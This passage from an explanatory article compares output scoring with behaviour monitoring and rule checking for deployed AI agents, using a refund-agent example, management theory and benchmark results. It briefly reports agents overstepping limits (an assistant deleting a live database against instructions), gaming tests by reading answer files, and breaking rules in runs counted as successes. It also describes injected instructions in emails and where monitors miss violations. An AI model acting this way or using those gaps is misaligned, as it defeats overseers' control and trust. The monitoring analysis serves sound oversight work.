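# Output Tracking and Behaviour Management for Deployed AI Agents: What Each Measures and Where Each Fails

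## What counts as an agent's output and what counts as its behaviour

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works on a task in several steps and uses tools that read or change other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search records. There are broadly two ways to check whether an agent does its job properly. Output tracking means scoring what the agent delivers and following the scores over time. Behaviour management means stating how the agent should act, recording how it does act, detecting departures and correcting them. Neither name is standard. The contrast is much older than AI agents and comes from research on how managers control employees.

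### A refund agent and four of its runs

In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that answers customers by chat. The agent can look up orders, verify a customer by sending a code to the phone number on file, read the date of a purchase, and issue refunds. The shop allows it to refund a purchase only after it has verified the customer and checked that the purchase is no more than 30 days old.

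Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent to return a £40 kettle. A run is the agent's attempt at the task, from instruction to stop. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of what the agent read, wrote, said and did in the run. Here, it read the message, sent the code, looked up the order, paid £40 and wrote a reply. The trace is the stored record of that trajectory. It may leave parts out, for example if the shop logs each use of a tool but not the data that came back.

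The output is what the run delivers: the reply to the customer and the state in which the run leaves the shop's payment and order systems. The definition includes that state because an agent's own account of it can be false. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, where the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same caution to research agents. It uses a language model for scoring, which receives the raw event log along with the agent's reported results and is instructed to treat those results as claims to check against the log.

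Behaviour is what the agent does during runs, including steps that don't show in the output. Reading the purchase date is such a step, because it doesn't change the shop's database. A deviation is a departure from either a written rule or a baseline, which is a record of past behaviour used to compare new behaviour. Paying before verifying the customer breaks the shop's rule. Looking up the same order nine times instead of the usual once breaks no rule but departs from the baseline. Drift is a lasting change in behaviour or performance across runs, so one odd run doesn't count. For example, the agent's behaviour has drifted if it skipped the date check in one run out of a hundred all spring and in one out of ten all summer.

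Here, a refund counts as right if the shop owes that amount to the person who receives it. Four kinds of run are then possible.

| | Both checks done | Both checks skipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Right refund** | The agent verifies the customer, finds that the purchase is 12 days old and pays back £40. | The agent pays back £40 at once. The customer happens to be genuine and the purchase happens to be 12 days old. |
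| **Wrong refund** | The agent verifies the customer, finds that the purchase is 12 days old and pays back £400 by mistake. | The agent pays £40 at once to a stranger who has got hold of the order number. |

Someone who scores only outputs can tell the upper row from the lower one, but can't distinguish the two runs with a right refund, because both have the same £40 refund, customer and closing message. Someone who looks only at whether the agent did the two checks can tell the left column from the right one, but will pass the run that overpaid by £360. Separating all four cells requires both observations. Anthropic's guide outlines a grading scheme for a refund task that uses both. One grader looks at the end state (ticket resolved, refund processed), and another looks for the required steps, including a call to an identity-verification tool. If every grader has to pass, a correct refund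 without verification fails.

The border between outputs and behaviour is less firm than it looks in the table, and a company can move it by changing what its tools record. If the verification tool writes a dated entry into the customer's file, a missing entry is part of the state that the run leaves behind, so a scorer of outputs can catch the skipped check without opening a trace. A rule about steps can also catch a wrong output. For example, a rule to compare the refund with the price paid before paying would have caught the £400.

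Some parts of the trajectory are also better evidence than others. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for scoring agents without a judge model, ignores that text and scores only externally observable traces, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. If the refund agent writes that it has verified the customer, that is a claim, but a logged call to the verification tool is evidence that it tried to.

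### One run or many, measuring or correcting

Discussions of the subject often confuse what someone observes (the output or the path to it) with the span they observe it over (one run or many). Output tracking and behaviour management can each usefully cover either span. For a single run, the shop can ask whether the refund was right and whether the agent did the checks before it paid. Over many runs, it can ask what share of refunds was right this month compared with last, and how often the agent did the checks in 10,000 runs.

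Teams commonly track outputs over months. Anthropic recommends that once an agent reliably passes a set of tests, the team should keep running them continuously to catch drift, and these tests can check the end state alone. Some facts about outputs appear only over several runs. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which matters to a shop whose customers each expect the right refund. Some facts about behaviour also appear only over several runs. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists the escalation rate among its behavioural metrics for agents.

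AWS also distinguishes three kinds of drift. In data drift the inputs change, as when the shop gets a wave of returned gifts in January. In concept drift the right response to the same input changes, as when the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. Performance drift is a decline in the quality of outputs. Data drift and concept drift start in the agent's surroundings, and only performance drift is by definition a change in how well the agent does. AWS warns that a team that confuses the three risks fixing the wrong thing.

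Tracking also differs from management in that it only measures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, with tracking as one example; the findings can then feed back into the system's design. Management includes that later step, so it needs a feedback loop, a path by which measurements lead to a change in the agent, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. The non-profit Partnership on AI includes correction in its definition of "real-time failure detection", in which automated systems track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person.

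Behaviour management therefore includes intervention as well as measurement, whereas output tracking only measures. But a shop can correct its agent on the evidence of outputs alone, for example by rewriting the instructions after a bad month, and it can log every step for a year without changing anything. If behaviour management prevents more harm than output tracking, part of the reason may be that it includes intervention, rather than that it watches the agent's steps. Early intervention does depend on watching those steps, however. To stop a wrong refund before the money leaves, the shop has to act on what the agent has done so far, because there is no refund yet to score.

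### Behaviour control and output control in organisations

The management scholar William Ouchi drew the same distinction for human workers, in a 1975 paper with Maguire and then in a fuller theory. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) argues that an organisation needs measurement to control its employees, and that it can measure essentially two things: what they do and what results from it. Which of these it can use depends on how well it understands the process that turns work into results and how well it can measure the results.

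| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs easy to measure** | Behaviour control or output control (the Apollo moon programme) | Output control (a fashion boutique) |
| **Outputs hard to measure** | Behaviour control (a tin-can plant) | Neither; selection, training and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, engineers know exactly which steps produce a proper can, so a supervisor who sees every worker and machine follow them knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write such steps for a boutique's dress buyer. The owner can, however, measure how far each buyer's leftover dresses have to be marked down, how fast the stock turns over and what profit it makes. A superior can use that evidence to order changes in the buyer's decisions without seeing how the buyer made them. The Apollo programme could be controlled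 either way, since engineers could specify every step and anyone could tell whether the capsule had come back. Ouchi's general rule for such cases is to use whichever form of control costs less. A single failure would have been so expensive that Apollo used hundreds of controllers to monitor each step. Neither method works for a research laboratory. A discovery may take decades to show its worth, so the laboratory chooses its people carefully and relies on the values their profession has taught them.

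Ouchi expected to find mixed types of control. In a parts warehouse he studied, the foreman watched his workers, asked them why they did a job a particular way, moved them to other jobs, and checked each worker's recorded output at the end of the day. Such supervision is expensive. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, some 150 of them managers. The same division's purchasing department bought around 100,000 different items a year with a staff of only 22, because suppliers' competing bids gave buyers most of the information they needed.

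Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, joined this account to agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how a principal delegates work to an agent (here a person or a firm). A principal who cannot see what the agent does can either buy information about behaviour, through budgets, reports or layers of management, or pay for results. Results depend partly on luck, so Eisenhardt notes that "good outcomes can occur despite poor efforts" and the reverse. These are two of the four cells in the refund table, the right refund without checks and the wrong refund with them. Paying for results also makes the employee bear the risk of bad luck, and the employee will want a higher wage in return.

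She tested the combined theory on 54 specialty shops in one Californian shopping centre. She counted a plain salary or hourly wage as behaviour control, and a pay plan with a commission on sales as outcome control. Her four variables classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% if every shop were assigned to the larger group. The strongest predictor was how far the selling job could be made routine. Shops where the job involved more personal service were more likely to pay commission.

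She disagreed with Ouchi and Maguire's view that the two forms of control do not substitute for each other. Small chains in her sample, for which commissions are costly to administer, supervised their staff more closely, and she interpreted this as substitution. The evidence is thin, because she measured supervision by floor space, number of employees and salespeople per supervisor, and small chains may just have small shops. Where information is concerned, the refund table gives a reason to side with Ouchi and Maguire, since neither outputs nor behaviour can be worked out from the other.

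The refund agent meets Ouchi's two conditions only in part. The shop understands the two checks well enough to write them down as a rule that a program could test, but it understands less well how to calm an angry customer or decide whether a kettle arrived broken. Some of the output is easy to measure, since the amount paid is in the database within seconds. But the shop may find out whether the money went to the right person only weeks later, when the real customer complains, or never. For the amount, the agent is therefore like Apollo, where either form of control works. For the customer's identity, it is closer to the tin-can plant, and the shop has good reason to watch how the agent checks it. An agent that writes advertisements would be like the boutique, and one that does open-ended research would be like the laboratory.

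Not all of the theory applies to AI agents. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue for borrowing from organisation science, but warn that language-model agents lack human experience and get their incentives from a reward function rather than an employment contract. A program does not ask for higher pay when its results depend on luck. Eisenhardt notes that without risk aversion, the choice between the two forms depends on what each costs to measure. The shop faces this simpler comparison. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, a later study of how firms control the building of information systems, calls the earlier theory incomplete for complex, non-routine work and proposes knowledge of the task as a key determinant of the type of control. To judge its agent's steps, the shop needs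 someone who knows how a refund should be handled.

### Other names for the same contrast

Researchers have not settled on a pair of terms for an AI agent's output and behaviour, and Rao and colleagues describe the common terminology of monitoring as nascent. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses "outcome evaluation" and "process evaluation", which are probably the closest to a plain pair. *AgentAtlas* (2026) separates the correctness of the outcome, the quality of the trajectory and the quality of the agent's control decisions, i.e., whether it was right to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover when it did. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) contrasts monitoring execution traces for deviations from expected patterns with matching the text of inputs and outputs. Engineers who run such systems tend to use the term "observability".

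"Behaviour" is the most easily misunderstood of these terms. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent behavior" for performance as a user perceives it from outside, treating the agent as a black box. This covers task completion, output quality, speed and cost. The paper classes tool use and planning, which most other authors would call behaviour, as "capabilities". Official guidance may not distinguish behaviour from output at all. The Australian Government's addendum on agents to its AI technical standard lists rule-following, goal drift, unexpected behaviour patterns, unintended outputs and sequences of actions together as things to monitor.

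## The case for tracking outputs

Supporters of output tracking argue that people use an agent for its results. A customer who returns a kettle wants £40 back and does not care whether the agent looked up the order before or after it sent the code. Supporters add that a task usually has many valid paths, so a scorer who insists on one will fail good solutions that nobody foresaw. They also argue that a program can often check an end state without anyone interpreting what the agent did.

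### Why a fixed path makes a poor test

Anthropic found that tests requiring an agent to make particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Its guide concludes that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises developers of coding agents to avoid enforcing a rigid sequence of tools for complex tasks, and to check whether the agent solved the problem successfully and safely.

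Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, illustrate the difference. In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and a run passes if it leaves the database in a target state. That target comes from one correct sequence of tool calls, but as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, any other sequence that reaches the same state also counts as correct. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a run only if the agent made every call in a reference solution, with the same parameters and the same results from each tool. Suppose the reference solution looks up the kettle order by its order number, and the agent looks it up by the customer's email address. Both refund £40, so the run passes the end-state check but fails the stricter one. The stricter rule also has no explicit penalty for extra calls, so an agent that makes all the expected calls and then pays the refund again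 could pass.

A test that requires a fixed end state can also fail a good run. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight in τ2-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. The run failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. The airline might object to it. Scoring results avoids disputes about how the agent should have reached them, but someone still has to decide which results are good and for whom.

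The path an agent takes also gives some information about the result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same task repeatedly and compared their tool calls. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (average similarity of 0.87) but varied more in the values they passed to each tool (0.69). The variation in values had no significant relation to success, which supports the case against scoring exact calls. But agents were correct 90.2% of the time when the sequence of tools stayed similar between runs, and 61.2% when it varied more. Hard tasks may cause both erratic sequences and failures, so this doesn't show that forcing a fixed sequence would help.

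Anthropic's advice has exceptions. Once tests cover the main result of a coding task, Anthropic says it is often useful to grade the transcript as well, for example by having a model assess how the agent used its tools. For agents that talk to customers, the conversation is part of the product, so a grader may judge its tone or check that it stays within a set number of turns. Some tests measure the choice of tool itself. Anthropic checked whether its browser agent chose sensibly between extracting a page's text and taking screenshots, which differ in speed and in the amount of text the model has to process. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, which requires a grader to look at the agent's steps. For example, a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately.

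### Five ways to score outputs

| Method | What it observes | When the signal arrives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state comparison | Databases, files or settings after the run, compared with a target | Seconds after the run | A correct target for each task, and test systems that someone can reset |
| Tests run on the product | Whether the delivered program works | Seconds to hours after the run | Writing and maintaining the tests |
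| Judge model | How well an answer meets written criteria | Seconds to minutes after the run | A model call for each score, and human scoring to calibrate the judge |
| User ratings | The opinion of users who respond | Minutes to days after the run | Little to collect, more to interpret |
| Business measures | Later events, such as reopened tickets | Days or weeks after the run | Enough customers for a fair comparison, and time |

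End-state comparison suits tasks that change records. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks for an order in the shop's underlying system as well as on the confirmation page. OSWorld, which gives agents control of a whole computer, uses scripts to inspect files, application settings, databases and parts of the screen.

Tests of an agent's output work well for software. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, an agent has to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. One test submits an empty password and another submits none, and the fix passes only if the program rejects both. Such tests are fast and cheap to repeat, but they can be wrong. Some tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can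 reproduce research results. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991… After researchers fixed the grading and tasks and ran the model in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%.

Many answers have no single correct form. A judge model can score a research report, for example, on whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts and whether the sources are authoritative. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension, allowing it to answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and regularly comparing its scores with those of experts. Judge models cost more than checks written in code and may score the same answer differently from one run to the next.

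The remaining two methods use data from real customers. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends collecting thumbs up or down, ratings and written comments, along with business measures such as conversion rate, resolution time and customer satisfaction. Each method catches failures that the others miss. AWS warns against collecting ratings without recording the agent version, because the team can't then tell whether a change helped.

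A shop could also count how many customers reopen a ticket after the agent has closed it. This count can lag, because a customer whose refund never arrives may notice only on the next bank statement. It is also ambiguous, because it falls when customers give up. To compare two versions of the agent, the shop can run an A/B test, giving some customers the new version and others the old one over the same period, so that a wave of January returns affects both groups. Anthropic says such tests take days or weeks to produce a significant result and give little indication of why the numbers changed.

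Even a quick and precise score can mislead a team about why a result changed. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an evaluation in which a model seemed to have improved. An engineer, Buleandra, found that the model had worked around a defect in the program that ran the agent. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The score had correctly detected a difference, but he had to examine more than the score to find the reason.

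### Success on every attempt

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work where somebody can test several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code, but not work where each attempt takes effect, such as sending a customer a refund.

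To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every chosen run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate for three in a row is C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 56/120, or about 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. The number of runs has to be at least k, so reliability over eight attempts costs at least eight times as much to measure as a single attempt at each task.

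Two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing every task, while another always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of runs, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The shop can send the tenth kind of task to an employee, but it can't predict when the first agent will fail.

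Actual agents seem to fall between these extremes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each task in *τ-bench*. On the shop tasks, it succeeded in 79% of runs, and it succeeded in all four runs on 58% of tasks (pass^4). If every task had the same 79% chance of success, pass^4 would be 39%. On the airline tasks, the success rate was 60% and pass^4 was 44%, compared with 13% under equal chances. GPT-5's failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks.

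The average pass^k may not change even if a new version becomes more reliable on ten tasks and less reliable on ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs of each task before and after a change. A team that tests its agent only on short tasks will probably overestimate how reliably it does long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found, across 23,392 runs, that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became more complex, with complexity depending on both duration and subject.

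### Measurements of current agents

The broadest recent comparison is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times, across 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong target answers.

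They scored outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is always the same. For robustness, they divided the success rate under altered conditions by the normal rate. They reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result and compared its answer with whether it had succeeded.

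Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the combined reliability score improved only slightly. That improvement was moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well. Rewording was more of a problem, and some models lost accuracy when the same request was written in the casual, abbreviated style people use when typing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to large models having more ways to solve a task.

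They also measured how similar the agents' paths were, but suggest leaving this out of the total where varied paths are desirable. An agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked.

The consistency figures in the preprint were too low, and the researchers have since corrected them. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, hosted by Princeton, explains that the preprint's formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results.

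The corrected measure also differs from what a customer would call reliable, because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model. Consistency hardly changed, but the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed rose from about 55% to about 75%, a large improvement for a customer who wants the right result both times. That chance is roughly the average of p², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It can be calculated from the reported figures because outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 4 times the average of p², minus 4 times the average of p, plus 1.

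Results on other tasks are mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on diagnosing faults in computer systems, running them three times on each fault. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of faults that an agent diagnosed at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share that it diagnosed in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. On this task the stronger model mainly improved reliability, contrary to the general pattern that Rabanser and colleagues found.

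The newest models still fail on harder tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) has agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both of two trials on five of the 18 tasks, and on seven when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on six tasks with or without guidance, but guidance cut the average gap between its scores on the two trials from 16.0 to 7.1 percentage points. The count of tasks passed twice doesn't reflect that improvement.

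These figures do not predict how an agent will perform in a particular shop. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks and one agent program for each, and a different program could change the results. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so agents that run with it may be less reliable. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

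### Unscored harm and wider output checks

People who favour output tracking accept that it is harder after launch, because real customers' requests don't come with correct answers as test tasks do. Anthropic lists this lack of a reference answer among the weaknesses of monitoring live systems. The shop can have an employee work out the correct refund for a random sample of requests. If the employee finds 10 wrong refunds among 200, the true error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%, so a modest increase in errors could go unnoticed for some time.

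User ratings don't close this gap. Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse, self-selected and biased towards severe problems, and says it rarely explains what went wrong. Ratings can also miss errors in the customer's favour, since someone who receives £400 for a £40 kettle has little reason to complain.

Some harm occurs outside what a scorer examines. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A test that examined only the assistant's code would have missed the deletion. They also imagine two file-management agents with the same 80% success rate. When the first fails, it puts a file in the wrong folder, while the second has permanently deleted shared documents. A run can also count as a success even though the agent broke a rule. Cao and colleagues judged that this happened in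 27–78% of successes, depending on the model and domain.

Agents can also reach correct answers through shortcuts. The Princeton researchers audited their own tests and found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in the test folder or from copies online. A copied answer matches the key as well as one the agent worked out. Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an advantage in some internal tests by reading records left over from earlier attempts. The company recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment and regularly reading transcripts to check that the scores are fair.

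People usually respond to these problems by widening the output check. The shop can compare its whole database with the target, so that an agent that issues the correct refund still fails if it also changed another customer's address. The shop can also score the agent's messages as well as its payments. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The false promise changed no booking, but a judge model comparing the reply with the airline's policy could have caught it.

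A wider check can also count severe failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep safety out of their combined score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

Some wider checks cover events during the run. ToolSandbox, another benchmark of agents with tools, evaluates intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). In Anthropic's login example, one grader checks the security log for a record of a blocked attempt, which is still part of the end state. But Rabanser and colleagues have a judge model read the full record of the run to check whether an airline agent verified a customer's identity, which makes this a check of behaviour.

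Even a broad comparison of end states can miss a privacy breach. If the refund agent opens and closes a stranger's file, the comparison won't show it unless the shop logs who reads each file.

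## The case for managing behaviour

Output tracking scores the output after the agent has acted. People who favour managing behaviour argue that this is too late when nobody can reliably reverse the action, such as when the refund agent has paid £40 to a stranger.

Supporters of managing behaviour also point out that some outputs can't be verified for weeks. For example, it may take that long to learn whether a refund reached the right person, and by then the agent may have handled thousands of other requests in the same way. A log can show within seconds whether the agent sent the verification code to the phone number on file. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a position article (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), adds that an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of it until much later. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point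 of failure, but an agent can carry on without one.

An agent can break a rule through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, constructed four such runs. In one, the agent pays a refund before it checks the policy. In another, it makes a third transfer where the rule allows two. Each call also occurs in a run that follows the rules, so a filter that examines one call at a time misses all four violations. A checker that keeps track of earlier calls caught all four. Because the runs were constructed, they don't show how often such violations happen.

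### What a second signal adds

Economists have a formal version of this argument. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an employer who already pays by results gains from observing something else as well. The worker chooses an action *a*, such as how hard to work. The employer sees the result *x*, which depends on both the action and luck, and could also observe a signal *y*, such as a supervisor's report. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together, given *a*, splits into two factors:

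f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

In that case the action appears only alongside the result, so an employer who knows the result learns nothing more about the action from *y*. If the probability doesn't split this way, some contract that uses *y* makes both sides better off. This holds even if the signal is very noisy, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use.

The refund agent's log passes this test easily. Suppose 2% of requests come from strangers or concern old purchases. An agent that always does both checks handles every request correctly, and one that never checks and always pays is right 98% of the time. If the shop considers the two equally likely, one correct result raises the probability that its agent does the checks from 50% to only 50.5%. Fifty correct results in a row raise it to 73%. With a complete log, the shop can tell which agent it has after one run.

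Holmstrom's result doesn't establish how much a signal is worth to an employer, and the value may be negligible. He describes saving money by investigating only when the outcome is bad, or by investigating at random. The first method would work badly for the shop, because it would never examine a run in which the agent skipped both checks and happened to pay the right person.

The analogy between a deployed agent and a paid worker fails for random checks. The worker in Holmstrom's model dislikes effort and risk and responds to pay. If an inspection reveals the worker's action exactly and the employer can impose high penalties, even a tiny chance of inspection will make the worker act correctly. A deployed refund agent earns no wage, so inspecting one run in a hundred does nothing by itself to improve the other 99. The shop benefits from the inspection only if it acts on what it learns.

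The principle also has exceptions for paid workers. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that it can fail when a common mathematical shortcut for describing the worker's choice is invalid, but finds that a broader version holds except in rare, finely balanced cases.

### Stating and recording behaviour

Behaviour management starts with a statement of how the agent should act. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a written contract with five parts. For the refund agent, these could be:

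- the customer's authority and the evidence the agent needs, such as the order record
- the kind of request, here a return
- the acceptable outcomes, such as a refund, a justified refusal or a transfer to an employee
- the limits on the agent, such as a maximum payment
- a procedure for grading the run.

Any acceptable outcome satisfies the contract, which doesn't require a fixed sequence of calls. This partly answers the complaint that behaviour checks penalise good solutions nobody foresaw.

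The most developed common format for recording comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. OpenTelemetry calls the record of a single operation a span. The table applies its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* to a hypothetical refund.

| Field | Example | When the span includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | Always |
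| Tool name | issue_refund | Recommended |
| Call identifier | call_7f31 | Recommended if available |
| Tool type | function | Recommended if available |
| Error type | none here | Required if the call ended in an error |
| Arguments | order 1182, customer 553, £40 | Only if the shop opts in |
| Result | payment accepted | Only if the shop opts in |

By default, the span therefore records that the agent used the refund tool, but not how much it paid, whom it paid, or the conversation. TinyFish's company newsletter *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but omit details that matter to auditors: who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held.

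A missing span is also ambiguous. If the trace contains no verification, either the agent skipped it or nobody set up recording for that tool. Automatic recording may not cover tools that the shop's own code runs, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording for them by hand.

Agents often call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the agent's trace may then not be linked to the tool server's. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database vendor Greptime, OpenTelemetry now has conventions that connect the two traces if both sides pass on a shared identifier.

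The format is not yet stable. In May 2026, Greptime reported that the format still had "Development" status and no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to their own repository. Field names may change, and a check that searches for an old name could then fail unnoticed.

### Rules over actions and their order

Suppose the shop wants its agent to verify every customer before it pays a refund. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, the rule is:

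(¬refund U verify) ∨ G ¬refund

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The agent must either make no refund until it has verified the customer, or make no refund at all. The second option lets the agent refuse a request without verifying the customer.

A program can turn this formula into a checker with three states. The checker starts at "unverified". A verification moves it to "verified", where refunds are allowed. A refund from "unverified" moves it to "violated", and no later step can move it out. If the agent looks up the order, issues the refund and then verifies the customer, the checker reaches "violated" at the refund.

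This rule has loopholes. An agent could send a code, receive the wrong answer and issue the refund anyway, so the rule has to require a successful verification. The agent could also verify one customer and refund another. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language with variables, which the shop could use to require that each customer was successfully verified before receiving a refund. To enforce that requirement, the checker needs the arguments and results that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

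Xiao and colleagues tested rule checking on SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for seven kinds of customer service, such as banking and hotels. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks of each kind under four conditions.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None (tasks took 1.96 s) |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
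| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Rule checker | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Instructions and the second model both prevented most forbidden actions, but they also stopped many legitimate ones. With instructions, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 87% for procedures with one or two constraints to 18% for those with ten or more. With a weaker model, instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the rule checker still blocked 98%.

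These conditions favour rules, because Xiao and colleagues built theirs from the same published procedures that the benchmark tests. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software they used to develop the checker. When they applied the rules to stored traces from 23 models, the rules caught 75% of violations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure was only 55%, well below what the live test suggests. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe traces for 19 of the 23 models and 4.5% at most. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed violations to gaps in the rules rather than to misread traces.

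Rules about tool calls also miss harm that involves no forbidden call. In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and other material that the agents read. Of the attacks the checker missed, 82% led to no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task or influenced its reply.

Checking a rule takes little time because the program only compares a few fields and updates its state. Xiao and colleagues measured 0.16 milliseconds per call in the test with hidden instructions. *AgentSpec* (2025) took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its rules, in agent runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) reports 33 milliseconds per task, about 1% of a three-second model call, for a system that also writes an audit log and saves checkpoints.

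Overhead rises when a language model is involved. *VIGIL* (2026) makes each online decision in 0.27 seconds, but its full process takes 4.38 seconds per trace, almost all of it in one model call that translates the specification into a form a program can check. *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a model to judge critical system calls by coding agents, which raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 38%. These results can't be compared closely because the systems count different things, and many developers publish no figures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that five of six runtime systems did not quantify their overhead.

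### Measuring how well a run fits a process

Whereas a rule gives only a yes or no, conformance checking measures how closely a run follows a model of the permitted process. It comes from process mining, the study of business processes through the logs they leave. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), conformance checking takes a log and a process model, identifies where each trace (the record of one run) departs from the model, and calculates a score called fitness. Some techniques test separate rules, and others replay the trace through a diagram of the process. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes a third technique, alignment, as the state of the art.

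An alignment pairs the trace with the most similar permitted run. Suppose the shop's model requires the agent to read the message, verify the customer and check the date in either order, pay the refund, and reply. In this trace, the agent verified the customer only after paying:

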